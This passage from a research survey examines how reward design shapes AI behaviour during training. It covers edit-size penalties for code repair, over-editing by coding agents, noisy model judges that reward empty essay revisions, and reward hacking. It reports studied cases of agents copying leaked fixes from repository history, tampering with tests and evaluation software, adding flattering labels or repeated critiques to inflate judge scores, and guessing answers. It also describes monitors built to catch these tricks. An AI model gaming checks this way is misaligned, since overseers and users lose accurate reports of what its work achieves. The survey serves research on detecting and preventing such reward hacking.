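Later work found limits to text similarity as a reward. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), similarity scores below 0.5 tended to be unreliable, and training worked better when another model judged whether the two patches had a similar meaning. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), a string-matching reward reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning. A learned reward model improved performance significantly but led to more syntax errors.

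The alternative is to apply the patch and run tests on the repository. Two patches that look different but behave identically in the tests then earn the same reward. This rewards only the final state, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that such a reward can't show whether the agent copied a leaked solution or altered the tests.

### Tests that must keep passing

Tasks in the style of SWE-bench use two sets of tests. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, define them by running each test before and after the developers' own patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the patch and pass afterwards, so they check the new behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they serve as regression tests, checking that a patch hasn't broken anything. An agent solves the task only if every test in both sets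 passes.

Suppose a task has 3 fail-to-pass tests and 40 pass-to-pass tests, and let the score function Φ be the number of tests that pass. The table compares three ways of turning the test results into a reward.

| Edit | Points for fail-to-pass tests only | Signed difference in Φ | 1 if all tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes 3 tests, breaks none | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Fixes 3 tests, breaks 5 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
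| Fixes 2 tests, breaks none | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No edit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the pass-to-pass tests, the reward counts only gains, so an edit that breaks five tests gets the same reward as one that breaks none. Requiring every test to pass is stricter than using a signed difference, because one broken test cancels the whole reward no matter how many others the edit fixes.

The tests run only once per attempt, so an agent can't collect the gains-only reward repeatedly within a task. Over a series of tasks, however, it could earn reward for repairing features it broke earlier.

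Regression tests protect only the behaviour they cover. They also allow any amount of rewriting, as long as the tests pass.

### Training models to make smaller edits

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a training reward can cause over-editing. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, they trained models to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a hardware description language. A reward for correctness alone made the models better at repairing bugs, but their edits grew larger during training. Adding a penalty for large edits reversed this growth. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A small repair is a correct one that changes no more lines than the reference solution.

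| Training reward | Python, correct | Python, correct and small | Verilog, correct | Verilog, correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness + edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

A correctness reward gives the same score to a one-line repair and a complete rewrite if both are correct. In one example, the buggy code handled text input carefully but rounded halves in the wrong direction. The model trained only on correctness rewrote the function and introduced new errors, while the model trained with the penalty changed the two faulty lines.

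The penalty for larger edits could be very small. In the Python runs, a correct repair earned 1 point minus at most 0.05 for its size, and a wrong one earned 0. The penalty applied only when at least 80 percent of the attempts in a group were correct. But when every attempt in a group is correct, rewards differ only by edit size, and GRPO's scaling magnifies those differences. Composer 2's developers removed this effect, but it would help the training here.

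Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, also rewarded correctness and penalized excess editing. They planted bugs in working programs, so the smallest obvious repair was to undo the planted change. They measured the excess as the share of the code that the model changed minus the share that this repair would change. A failed repair received a reward of −0.2, and a working one received 0.1 minus the excess.

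A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rewarded only for correctness repaired 73.5 percent of programs with kinds of bugs it had not seen in training, with an average excess of 0.189. Trained with the full reward, it repaired 78.2 percent, with an average excess of 0.050. On real Java bugs, training with the full reward reduced the average edit from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens, while the repair rate barely changed, from 7.4 to 7.0 percent.

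This reward ranks a working repair below a failed one if the working repair's excess is greater than 0.3. That does little harm when a small repair always exists, as it did for these planted bugs. But it could teach a model not to attempt a redesign when a task needs one.

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, saw a model avoid necessary edits. They trained Olmo3 7B to change functions in Rust, a programming language, with a reward that multiplies two scores. The execution score gives 0.2 if the code compiles, up to 0.4 for tests that already passed and up to 0.4 for tests that should start passing. The similarity score is

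1/(1 + 0.33 × D/D_h),

where D is roughly the number of changed characters times the number of changed lines, and D_h is the same quantity for the developers' edit.

If a function still compiles without edits, a model that leaves it alone earns 0.6 for execution. The similarity score is almost 1, so the total is about 0.6. A perfect edit the same size as the developers' edit earns 0.75. A perfect edit that changes twice as many characters and lines has a D/D_h of about 4 and earns 0.43, less than doing nothing.

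After training, the model returned the function unchanged in 19.94 percent of cases. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the similarity score, which makes the model more cautious when it doesn't know how to complete the request. The 0.4 awarded for tests that already passed probably contributed, since the model earns it without making an edit. With a signed difference, making no edit would earn 0.

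Training still improved the model overall. It roughly halved the size of the edits, and on code written by Claude Haiku 4.5, the share that passed every test rose from 12.4 to 20.9 percent. The trained model also made smaller edits on tasks that both versions solved, so inaction doesn't explain the whole reduction. It typically erred by leaving out small changes the task required, such as replacing an old name everywhere it occurred.

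### Do coding agents change more than they need to?

The experiments with rewards used fairly small models and short programs. Several studies have measured the edits that larger models make, but those models are finished products whose training rewards are mostly secret, so the studies can't show what caused the behaviour.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. They undid each block of changes separately, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

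On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. But 61 percent of the extra edits were in test files, which the benchmark restores before grading, and 13 percent were documentation. On average, 11 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14 percent in a developer's. Under a stronger check, the agents' share was instead 4.5 percentage points higher than the developers'. That check also counts a block as needed if removing it has the same effect on behaviour as the developers' patch, which favours the developers.

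Penalizing agents by line count would be a poor way to discourage over-editing because it would also discourage them from writing useful tests. The tests that agents added caught 68 percent of the artificial bugs that Goel and colleagues planted in the patched code. Unneeded code is a more serious problem, since 89 percent of the blocks that the researchers could check changed how the program behaved.

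The agents wrote 83 percent of the unneeded code while constructing the fix and only 4 percent while exploring or debugging, so a tool that removes leftover debugging code would not help much. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, models that solved more tasks also left more unneeded code, with a correlation of −0.59 between the solve rate and the share of code that was needed. On SWE-bench Verified, there was almost no correlation. Training mainly on correctness might explain the DeepSWE result, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

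Over-editing looks much worse when the bug is tiny. Zhu and colleagues gave models 400 short functions with planted bugs, and in one case GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines when changing one line would have been enough. Across 50 model settings, asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess edit from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the repair rate by 2.3 percentage points. Some over-editing is therefore default behavior that models can avoid when asked. But Zhong and colleagues found that a strict prompt did not consistently make Olmo3 7B's edits smaller.

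Zhong and colleagues found that four open models made smaller edits to their own code than to other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, although only 7 were statistically significant.

Researchers can also measure churn by how soon somebody changes or deletes new code. GitClear, a company that analyses code, reported rising churn within two weeks in AI-assisted projects. This suggested that agents write disposable code, which developers merge quickly and soon replace. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that whether the evidence supports this idea depends on how researchers measure survival. Even a reliable churn rate would not distinguish between correcting a mistake and extending a useful feature.

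### What happens when agents build on their own code?

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programs to write and then extend in stages, with 196 stages in total. Each agent had to continue from its own earlier code. Tests from earlier stages still applied as regression tests.

The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 percent of the stages. It passed the new tests at 28.1 percent, so counting only those would nearly double its score. Edits that broke working code may not explain the whole difference, because an agent also fails an earlier test if it never met that requirement.

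The code also became harder to work with. In 77 percent of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity was in functions that were already complicated, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5 percent. Both measures also rose in human-written repositories, but less often and more slowly. Telling the agents to write clean code improved their initial code but did not slow the decline.

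*SWE-Milestone* (2026) similarly reports that models scoring over 80 percent on isolated tasks scored at most 38 percent when each task built on their previous work. The models kept adding features but failed to prevent regressions, and errors accumulated faster than the models could fix them.

Unlike these studies, Pan and colleagues separated the effect of messy code from that of broken features. They gave agents the same task twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier changes. Across 1,996 pairs, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points.

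Two-thirds of the agents' starting repositories already failed some earlier tests. In 28 percent of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step, so the failures include unfinished work as well as damage. Only 1.9 percent of the attempts that began with such failures ended with every test passing.

The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task. Agents then did 2.7 points better starting from their own code than from the developers' (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). The size of the earlier edit made no measurable difference to success on the next task. Failed tests therefore mattered much more to the next agent than large edits, which is a good reason to include regression tests in the reward. However, the sequences were only three tasks long, and the study did not measure how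 hard the code was for people to read.

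## Does rewarding revisions make text better or only different?

A model rewarded for revising text receives reward whenever the judge's score rises, even if the text is no better. Tests can check a code edit and an answer key can check a corrected mathematics answer, but an essay has neither. Much of the evidence comes from repeated prompting, in which a program asks a trained model to revise a text several times without changing the model. Fewer studies involve training.

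### Why writing is harder to score than code

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, collected 4,729 human judgements about which of two texts was better written. Leading language models of the time, given no examples, agreed with these judgements only slightly more often than chance. One model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature.

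Later models do somewhat better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on one part of this collection, where it chose the text that people preferred in 63 percent of pairs. On a set of mostly general chat, science and code questions, it agreed with people 82 percent of the time. Only one person labelled each writing pair, so some of the disagreement probably reflects differences in taste.

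A judge's scores can also vary when it grades the same work again. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) had seven recent models grade data analyses and the accompanying short papers. When the same model graded the same work three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points out of 100 on average.

### How much reward can noise produce?

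Suppose a model revises a draft ten times without making it better or worse. Each of the eleven drafts gets a score equal to its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between two successive scores then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2σ. A gains-only reward ignores the negative differences, so on average each revision earns

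√2σ/√(2π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

Ten revisions earn about 5.6σ. Signed differences earn zero on average.

Noise also adds nothing on average to an end-state reward if the model always submits its last draft. But many systems keep the draft with the highest score, and the highest of eleven noisy scores averages about 1.6σ above the true quality. The table shows the average apparent improvement when the real improvement is zero.

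| Revisions | Gains-only reward | Signed differences, last draft submitted | End-state reward, best-scoring draft kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56σ | 0 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 5.6σ | 0 | 1.6σ |
| 100 | 56σ | 0 | 2.5σ |

Keeping the best draft also rewards revisions that change the text without improving it, although the reward grows much more slowly with the number of revisions. Rewarding signed differences between scores no longer protects against this if the model sees each score and can stop after one that is high by chance.

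If two scores for the same text differ by 4 points on average, σ is about 3.5 points. Ten empty revisions would then earn about 20 points under a gains-only reward and between 5 and 6 points if the system keeps the best draft.

Scoring the chosen draft again and using only the new score as the reward removes this advantage. Averaging four independent scores for every draft halves it. A designer could also subtract a margin from each gain. With a margin of 2σ, the average gains-only reward for an empty revision falls from 0.56σ to 0.05σ, but real improvements smaller than the margin receive very little reward.

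Results from Chakrabarty and colleagues support giving more attention to large differences in score. They trained their own judges on paragraphs that professional writers had edited, and the best judge reached 74 percent accuracy on the collection. When such a judge chose among several revisions of a draft, experienced writers agreed with it 66 percent of the time, rising to 72 percent when the scores were more than one point apart.

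Real scores don't follow the normal distribution closely. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three models to rate writing from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Three values made up 76 percent of the scores from Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a trivial edit might leave a text's score unchanged or move it by a whole point. More importantly, some errors aren't random, so averaging repeated scores cannot remove them.

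### Labels that raise the score

Popov had each model score four texts under six filenames, 152 times per combination. The filenames attributed the same text to different people or AI models, or to nobody. On average, these labels changed the scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the gap between two filenames reached 0.85 points when Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one of the texts. Whether a label raised or lowered the score depended on the text and on the model doing the scoring.

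Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested whether a language model judge scores an answer higher when told that it has been revised. They added a statement such as "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined" to answers to 4,500 questions, leaving the answers themselves unchanged. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as judge, the average score on a ten-point scale rose by 0.41 to 1.15 points on each of the nine sets of questions. None of the other flattering changes they tried, such as attributing the answer to a better model, clearly raised the scores.

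A model could exploit this preference by adding the statement to its second draft. A signed difference reward would give it about 0.8 points for an otherwise unchanged text, because the judge no longer measures both drafts the same way. A gains-only reward would add points again each time the model removed the statement and put it back. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned a similar trick during training when it inserted self-praise into its predictions.

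Stronger judges may be less affected by such labels. The average increase across five kinds of flattering change was 0.24 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.02 with GPT-4.1. Removing filenames, version numbers and remarks about the revision before grading is an easy precaution with any judge.

### Essays with the same model as author and judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with repeated prompting, starting from 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, a model gave an essay feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and the same model, with different instructions, rewrote the essay. They tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

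Twenty-three human annotators scored the drafts using the same criteria. Three annotators graded each draft, and none saw more than one draft from the same series. The researchers also had the model grade each draft separately, without the conversation that had produced it.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the conversation and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's levelled off. The human scores rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, such as depth and style, they stopped rising after one rewrite or fell in the later rounds.

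The separate judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from judging within the conversation, not simply from using a model as the judge.

Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge were given. The gap between the judge's scores and people's scores appeared when both roles had the same history, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When one role had three rounds and the other had one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The gap was also smaller with GPT-4, and people gave its later drafts increasingly high scores.

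In one series by GPT-3.5, the judge's five scores added up to 29 for the original essay and to 38, 43 and 40 for the next three drafts. The draft that scored 43 differed from the previous one mainly by two extra sentences at the end, which restated a lesson about leadership that the essay had already drawn, but its score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The next draft was almost identical, but its total was 3 points lower. A gains-only reward would give this series 14 points, while signed differences would give it 11.

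The model in this experiment revised its work using scores and feedback in its context, with no further training. The same divergence can therefore appear in an ordinary writing tool that asks a model to improve its own work until the model rates it good enough.

### Repeated revision with newer models

Later experiments with repeated prompting are more encouraging, although most rely on models as judges. In Alexander's experiment, each of the seven models wrote projects for all seven graders, including itself. The writing model received a score and a comment on each of 26 criteria and could revise the project twice.

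The average score rose from 59 to 76 percent, with 13 points from the first revision and 5 from the second. Some of the increase came from repairing serious failures, such as presenting invented data as real. Without the submissions that scored zero, the average rose from 70 to 80 percent. The median paper also grew from about 3,600 to 4,300 words. After the second revision, 51 percent of the score changes were within the grader's margin of inconsistency.

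A control group of revisions made without feedback helps show what the grader contributed. When models other than the writer did the grading, final submissions averaged 73 percent with feedback and 65 percent without. Feedback made almost no difference to the strongest writer, Claude Opus 5.5, which reached 94 percent with it and 93 percent without.

On average, models scored their own final submissions 9 points higher than the other graders did. The gap ranged from 37 points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7 points lower for Claude Opus 5.5, partly because some models are lenient with everyone. Even strict graders can miss errors. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring submission, and only replacing real data with simulated data changed the scores substantially.

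In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to revise the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers ten times. With the randomness in the model's output set to zero, the first revision changed about 6 percent of the text and the last changed 0.03 percent. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average.

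A Gemini model compared the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts and chose the tenth every time. Its average score for clarity rose from 4.7 for the first revision to 5.0 for the tenth, and its average score for conciseness rose from 4.2 to 5.0. Those are large increases for so little further editing, and human ratings would be needed to tell whether readers notice the difference. The model's score for unnecessary changes also rose, from 1.0 for the original to 1.6.

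GPT-5.5 wasn't rewarded for continuing to edit, so it could stop when it found nothing more to change. Under a gains-only reward with a noisy judge, if it stopped, it would miss out on 0.56σ of reward for every revision it didn't make.

Other prompts don't settle down this way. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model kept refining its answers with no judge to reject bad revisions. The answers became wordier, and the ninth beat the sixth in only 40 percent of comparisons. Adding a judge between rounds made later answers beat earlier ones more consistently.

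### Damage from repeated edits

Every revision also gives the model another chance to damage what was already right. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this damage with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, they asked a model to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A model that made no errors would return the original ledger.

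They chained ten such pairs, making 20 edits, and tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. Each field had its own program for comparing the final document with the original. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg leaves the score unchanged. The table shows the three best models in the April 2026 study.

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
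|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. The losses in other fields came from occasional severe errors that accumulated. Giving four of the models tools for reading and writing files and running code made their results slightly worse, although Laban and colleagues used only a basic set-up.

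These edits are large transformations, so light polishing should do less damage per round. The experiment also used repeated prompting without any reward. But a reward for revising would encourage more rounds, and a general-purpose judge might not penalise the damage enough. Laban and colleagues tried generic ways of comparing documents, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, and none explained more than 25 percent of the variation in their specialised scores.

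### Training a model to write critiques

Wang and colleagues found two exploits during training. Their model compares two answers to a question, writes critiques of them and chooses the better one. Part of its reward depends on how well its critiques match human critiques of the same answers.

They first measured the match by recall, the share of the human points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its performance on benchmarks. Recall works like a gains-only reward because each extra critique might match a human point, and a wrong or trivial one carries no penalty.

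Recall had been the most accurate measure tried in an earlier check on 49 examples. When Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the points, recall identified good and bad critiques correctly 94 percent of the time. But it failed once the model learned to exploit it, like the PRMs that chose answers well but made poor training rewards.

The researchers switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match human ones. Suppose people made three points. A model that makes twelve points, including those three, has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 score of 0.4. A model that makes only two points, both matching, has a recall of 0.67, a precision of 1 and an F1 score of 0.8.

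This discouraged long lists of different critiques, but late in training the model began to repeat identical ones. Its responses became far too long, and the reward for its critiques rose while the reward for choosing the better answer fell. Repetition can raise F1 if the scoring model counts every copy as a match. If people made two points and the model makes one matching point and one wrong one, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Writing the matching point nine times raises precision to 0.9 and F1 to 0.64. The researchers rewarded only scores above 0.5, so the repetition would have earned the reward.

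They fixed this by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. Penalizing length alone might also have worked, but it would have discouraged critiques that were long because the answers had many faults.

### Training on the finished text

If only the finished text is rewarded, the model no longer earns a reward for each revision, but it can still learn which features the judge scores highly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model to write short stories, with rewards from a model trained to predict which stories people prefer.

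The reward rose throughout training, but the score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end. By then, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Scoring each story several times would not have fixed this, because the reward model's bias was consistent.

Baldo and colleagues therefore had another language model inspect a sample of stories every five training steps. It looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour and wrote penalties of 0.5 points each for them. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5.

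Other training methods for writing reward the edits more directly. *RLDE* (2026) scores a paragraph before and after every edit and rewards improvements in readability, fluency and grammar. It also counts drops in these measures, so an edit followed by its reversal should earn no net reward from them. It subtracts penalties for changes in meaning and length, since a model could otherwise make a text more readable by deleting the difficult parts.

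*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines two rewards. One is the share of the model's suggested edits that resemble human edits, and the other measures how appropriate the argument is after those edits are applied. Like an activity reward, the first can reward a human-looking edit that achieves nothing. But because it is a share, it can't exceed 1, however many such edits the model adds. If three of four edits look human, the share is 0.75, and adding six more that look human but achieve nothing raises it only to 0.9.

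### Scoring corrections or corrected sentences

Grammar correction shows how much the choice between scoring edits and scoring the result can matter. Suppose a learner writes:

*She go to school yesterday and buyed two book.*

A teacher changes "go" to "went", "buyed" to "bought" and "book" to "books". Two models suggest their own corrections:

- Model A: *She went to school yesterday and bought two book.*
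- Model B: *Yesterday, she went to school and bought two books.*

Metrics that score edits compare each model's changes with the teacher's. Model A makes two changes, both correct, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3. Model B makes all three corrections, but moving "yesterday" adds two more edits, one at the start of the sentence and one where the word used to be. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 1. A common way to combine precision P and recall R is the F₀.₅ score, which gives more weight to precision:

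F₀.₅ = 1.25PR/(0.25P + R).

Model A scores 0.91 and model B scores 0.65, even though model A's sentence still has one error and model B's has none. A metric that counted the remaining errors would rank model B higher.

Using the edit score as a training reward would discourage model B from rewording sentences unnecessarily, but it would also penalise good corrections that differ from the teacher's. Comparing the output with several teachers' corrections reduces this problem. Under the error count, any correct sentence gets full marks, including *She visited a museum yesterday and bought two books*, which changes what the learner meant. A reward based on the finished sentence therefore needs a separate check on its meaning.

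*CSRP* (2026), a method for correcting Chinese text, uses GRPO to favour corrections that improve the text more per edit, with the aim of reducing over-correction. Suppose a text has three errors, and the reward is the number of errors removed divided by the number of edits. Model A, which removes two errors with two edits, would score 1, and model B, which removes all three with five edits, would score 0.6. But a model that only changed "go" to "went" and left the other two errors would also score 1, so the reward must also give credit for how many errors the model removes.

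## Is rewarding only the final result safer?

Rewarding only the final result is safer against loops and padding, because an agent earns nothing by repeating work or adding steps. But an outcome reward is only as good as the check on the final result. In 2026, several research groups found coding agents that passed their tests without solving the problem, for instance by copying someone else's solution.

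### Why loops and extra steps earn nothing

An agent can collect an outcome reward only once per attempt, so it can earn more only by passing the final check more often. If the check is sound, that means completing the task more often.

Some checks come close to this ideal. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi on its language models, describes cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must find an input that triggers a particular bug. A large program can crash in many ways, so the checker accepts an input only if the error type and crash location both match those recorded for the original bug. An older method accepted any input that crashed the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one. That method rejected correct inputs when the repair was incomplete, and unrelated differences between the versions could change the result.

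Outcome rewards don't discourage extra steps either. Xiaomi's researchers compared two training runs on coding tasks. In the first, the reward depended only on test results, and the attempts quickly grew longer until more of them hit the length limit. In the second, another model also ranked the successful attempts by quality, and attempts grew longer only slowly. Separate audits found that models trained without this ranking increasingly suppressed error messages, loosened checks on input and added code for situations that might never arise. These workarounds can help a program pass its tests but make it harder to maintain.

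### Finding the answer instead of working it out

Many coding tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed. The trainers restore the repository to its state before the fix, give the agent a description of the bug and run tests on the agent's final code. The fix is often still available in the repository's history, in a newer release of the software or on the web. An agent can pass the tests by finding and copying it.

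*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, looked for shortcuts in Qwen-Turbo's attempts at training tasks. The team had already deleted later history from the repositories and switched off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
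| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Most of these behaviours were associated with a lower pass rate. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that cleaning the repositories had made the behaviours less useful, but agents may also turn to shortcuts on tasks they are likely to fail anyway. Retrieving the solution was the clear exception, with a pass rate 12 points above average.

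A rare shortcut can supply a large share of the rewards. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on several kinds of agent task at once. In one early run, the model used leaked reference code in 12.3 percent of its attempts to build new software features, but in 42.8 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. Training reinforces rewarded attempts, so the leak influenced the model far more than its overall frequency suggests. The researchers then removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files.

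Models also take such shortcuts after training. Naman Jain (2026) of Cursor audited Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that it retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the repositories' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. If the audited share applies to the whole score, about 55 of Opus's 87 points came from retrieved fixes. It lost only 14 points under the restrictions, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

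How often models try to cheat depends heavily on the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, reports that the evaluator METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

### How well do countermeasures work?

The Qwen Team added a monitor to Qwen-Turbo's training. It records the commands an agent runs, the files it opens and edits, and its network use, then compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. A match lowers the reward for the part of the attempt that relied on a shortcut. Periodically, a reviewing agent inspects new attempts and adds recurring tricks to the list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

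| Result | Trained on tests only | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model solved far more problems without a detected shortcut, although its total pass rate was almost 8 points lower. Anyone who compared only test results would have chosen the other model. But the same kind of monitor supplied both the training penalty and these measurements, so a shortcut that it missed would count as a legitimate solution.

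Xiaomi's researchers tried to remove opportunities for hacking before training. They deleted build logs, leftover files and later history, and cut off network access. A "hack agent" then searched every environment for remaining leaks, and the researchers closed the ones it found and repeated the search until it found none. During training, a grader reset the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout the run.

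Making the answers unavailable doesn't necessarily stop a model from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux kernel. The models could read files and propose a patch, but they had no network access and the repositories contained no later history. On 18 of the tasks, at least one model ran commands that Gui classified as attempts to find the answer. Some models, including MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller of Xiaomi's two, searched the repository's internal storage or the rest of the disk after their honest attempts stalled.

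Gui argues that this is a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but the study doesn't compare models before and after such training. It also doesn't report a rate per run, and a few of the flagged commands, such as listing installed packages while repairing a build system, are ordinary engineering. All of Claude Opus 4.8's flags were of that kind. It behaved very differently in Jain's audit, so good behaviour on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee it on others.

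Trainers can also use a language model to detect cheating after the fact. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, reports that such a judge works well on unambiguous problems, and that adding hidden tests improves detection very little.

### Correct science answers by guess and check

A model can also reach a right answer by a shortcut when nothing has leaked. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for cases where a search, a guess or a remembered formula replaced the reasoning the problem was supposed to test. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until the product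 matched.

Such shortcuts appeared in 2.2 percent of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3 percent of those to competition problems and 37.4 percent of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. On the hard problems, they accounted for 8.2 to 44.1 percent of right answers, depending on the model.

A panel of language models made these judgements. On a sample that experts had also labelled, the panel found 61 percent of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds. But if those error rates held everywhere, the panel would overestimate the share of shortcuts wherever the true share is below about 30 percent.

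They also told three models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, but the share of answers that were right and properly derived fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. The models declined to answer 22.5 percent of the problems. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from shortcuts that the models could not replace with a derivation.

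Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on final answers causes models to take shortcuts. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and giving up earns 0, so this training rewards guessing over giving up. But the team ran no training experiment, and shortcuts became less common across three successive versions of both GPT and Gemini Pro.

Whether guessing is a fault depends on what the reward is for. Someone who only needs the six primes can multiply them to check them, but a trainer who wants the model to learn number theory has rewarded the wrong skill. Checking individual steps would not reliably help, because a numerical search can be free of errors. A step checker that Ren and colleagues tried passed 15 percent of the shortcut solutions and flagged 53 percent of the sound ones as faulty.

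### Overpaid paths and mismeasured results

A gains-only reward can fail even when every score is accurate, because the agent earns more along the way than its final state is worth. If the agent alters the tests, the final score itself is wrong. Signed differences prevent the excess reward, but they don't cancel an error in the final score, so the agent can still gain by falsifying the measurement, like the office robot that shuts off its camera. Suppose an agent starts from 0 and its repair is really worth 0.2, but it alters the tests so that they report 1. It earns 1 under either an outcome reward or signed differences. Signed differences might even make the trick easier to learn, because the agent gets 0.8 at the step where it alters the tests, while an outcome reward spreads the credit across all the steps.

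A copied repair is harder to classify. The code is correct and might satisfy a customer, but the trainers wanted to reward the ability to work out a repair, which the finished repository can't show. A reward that grades only the workspace, like the one in *Tev*, scores a copied solution as highly as an original one. To tell them apart, the trainer has to examine how the model arrived at the solution.

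Errors in the final check also affect honest agents. *The Verification Horizon* describes tests that check something unrelated to the task, or that pass only if the agent repeats a spelling mistake from the original code. *EvilGenie* includes problems where the tests accept only one of several valid answers. When that choice is arbitrary, an agent can hardly pass without copying the expected output or changing the tests. Cheating was much more common on such problems.

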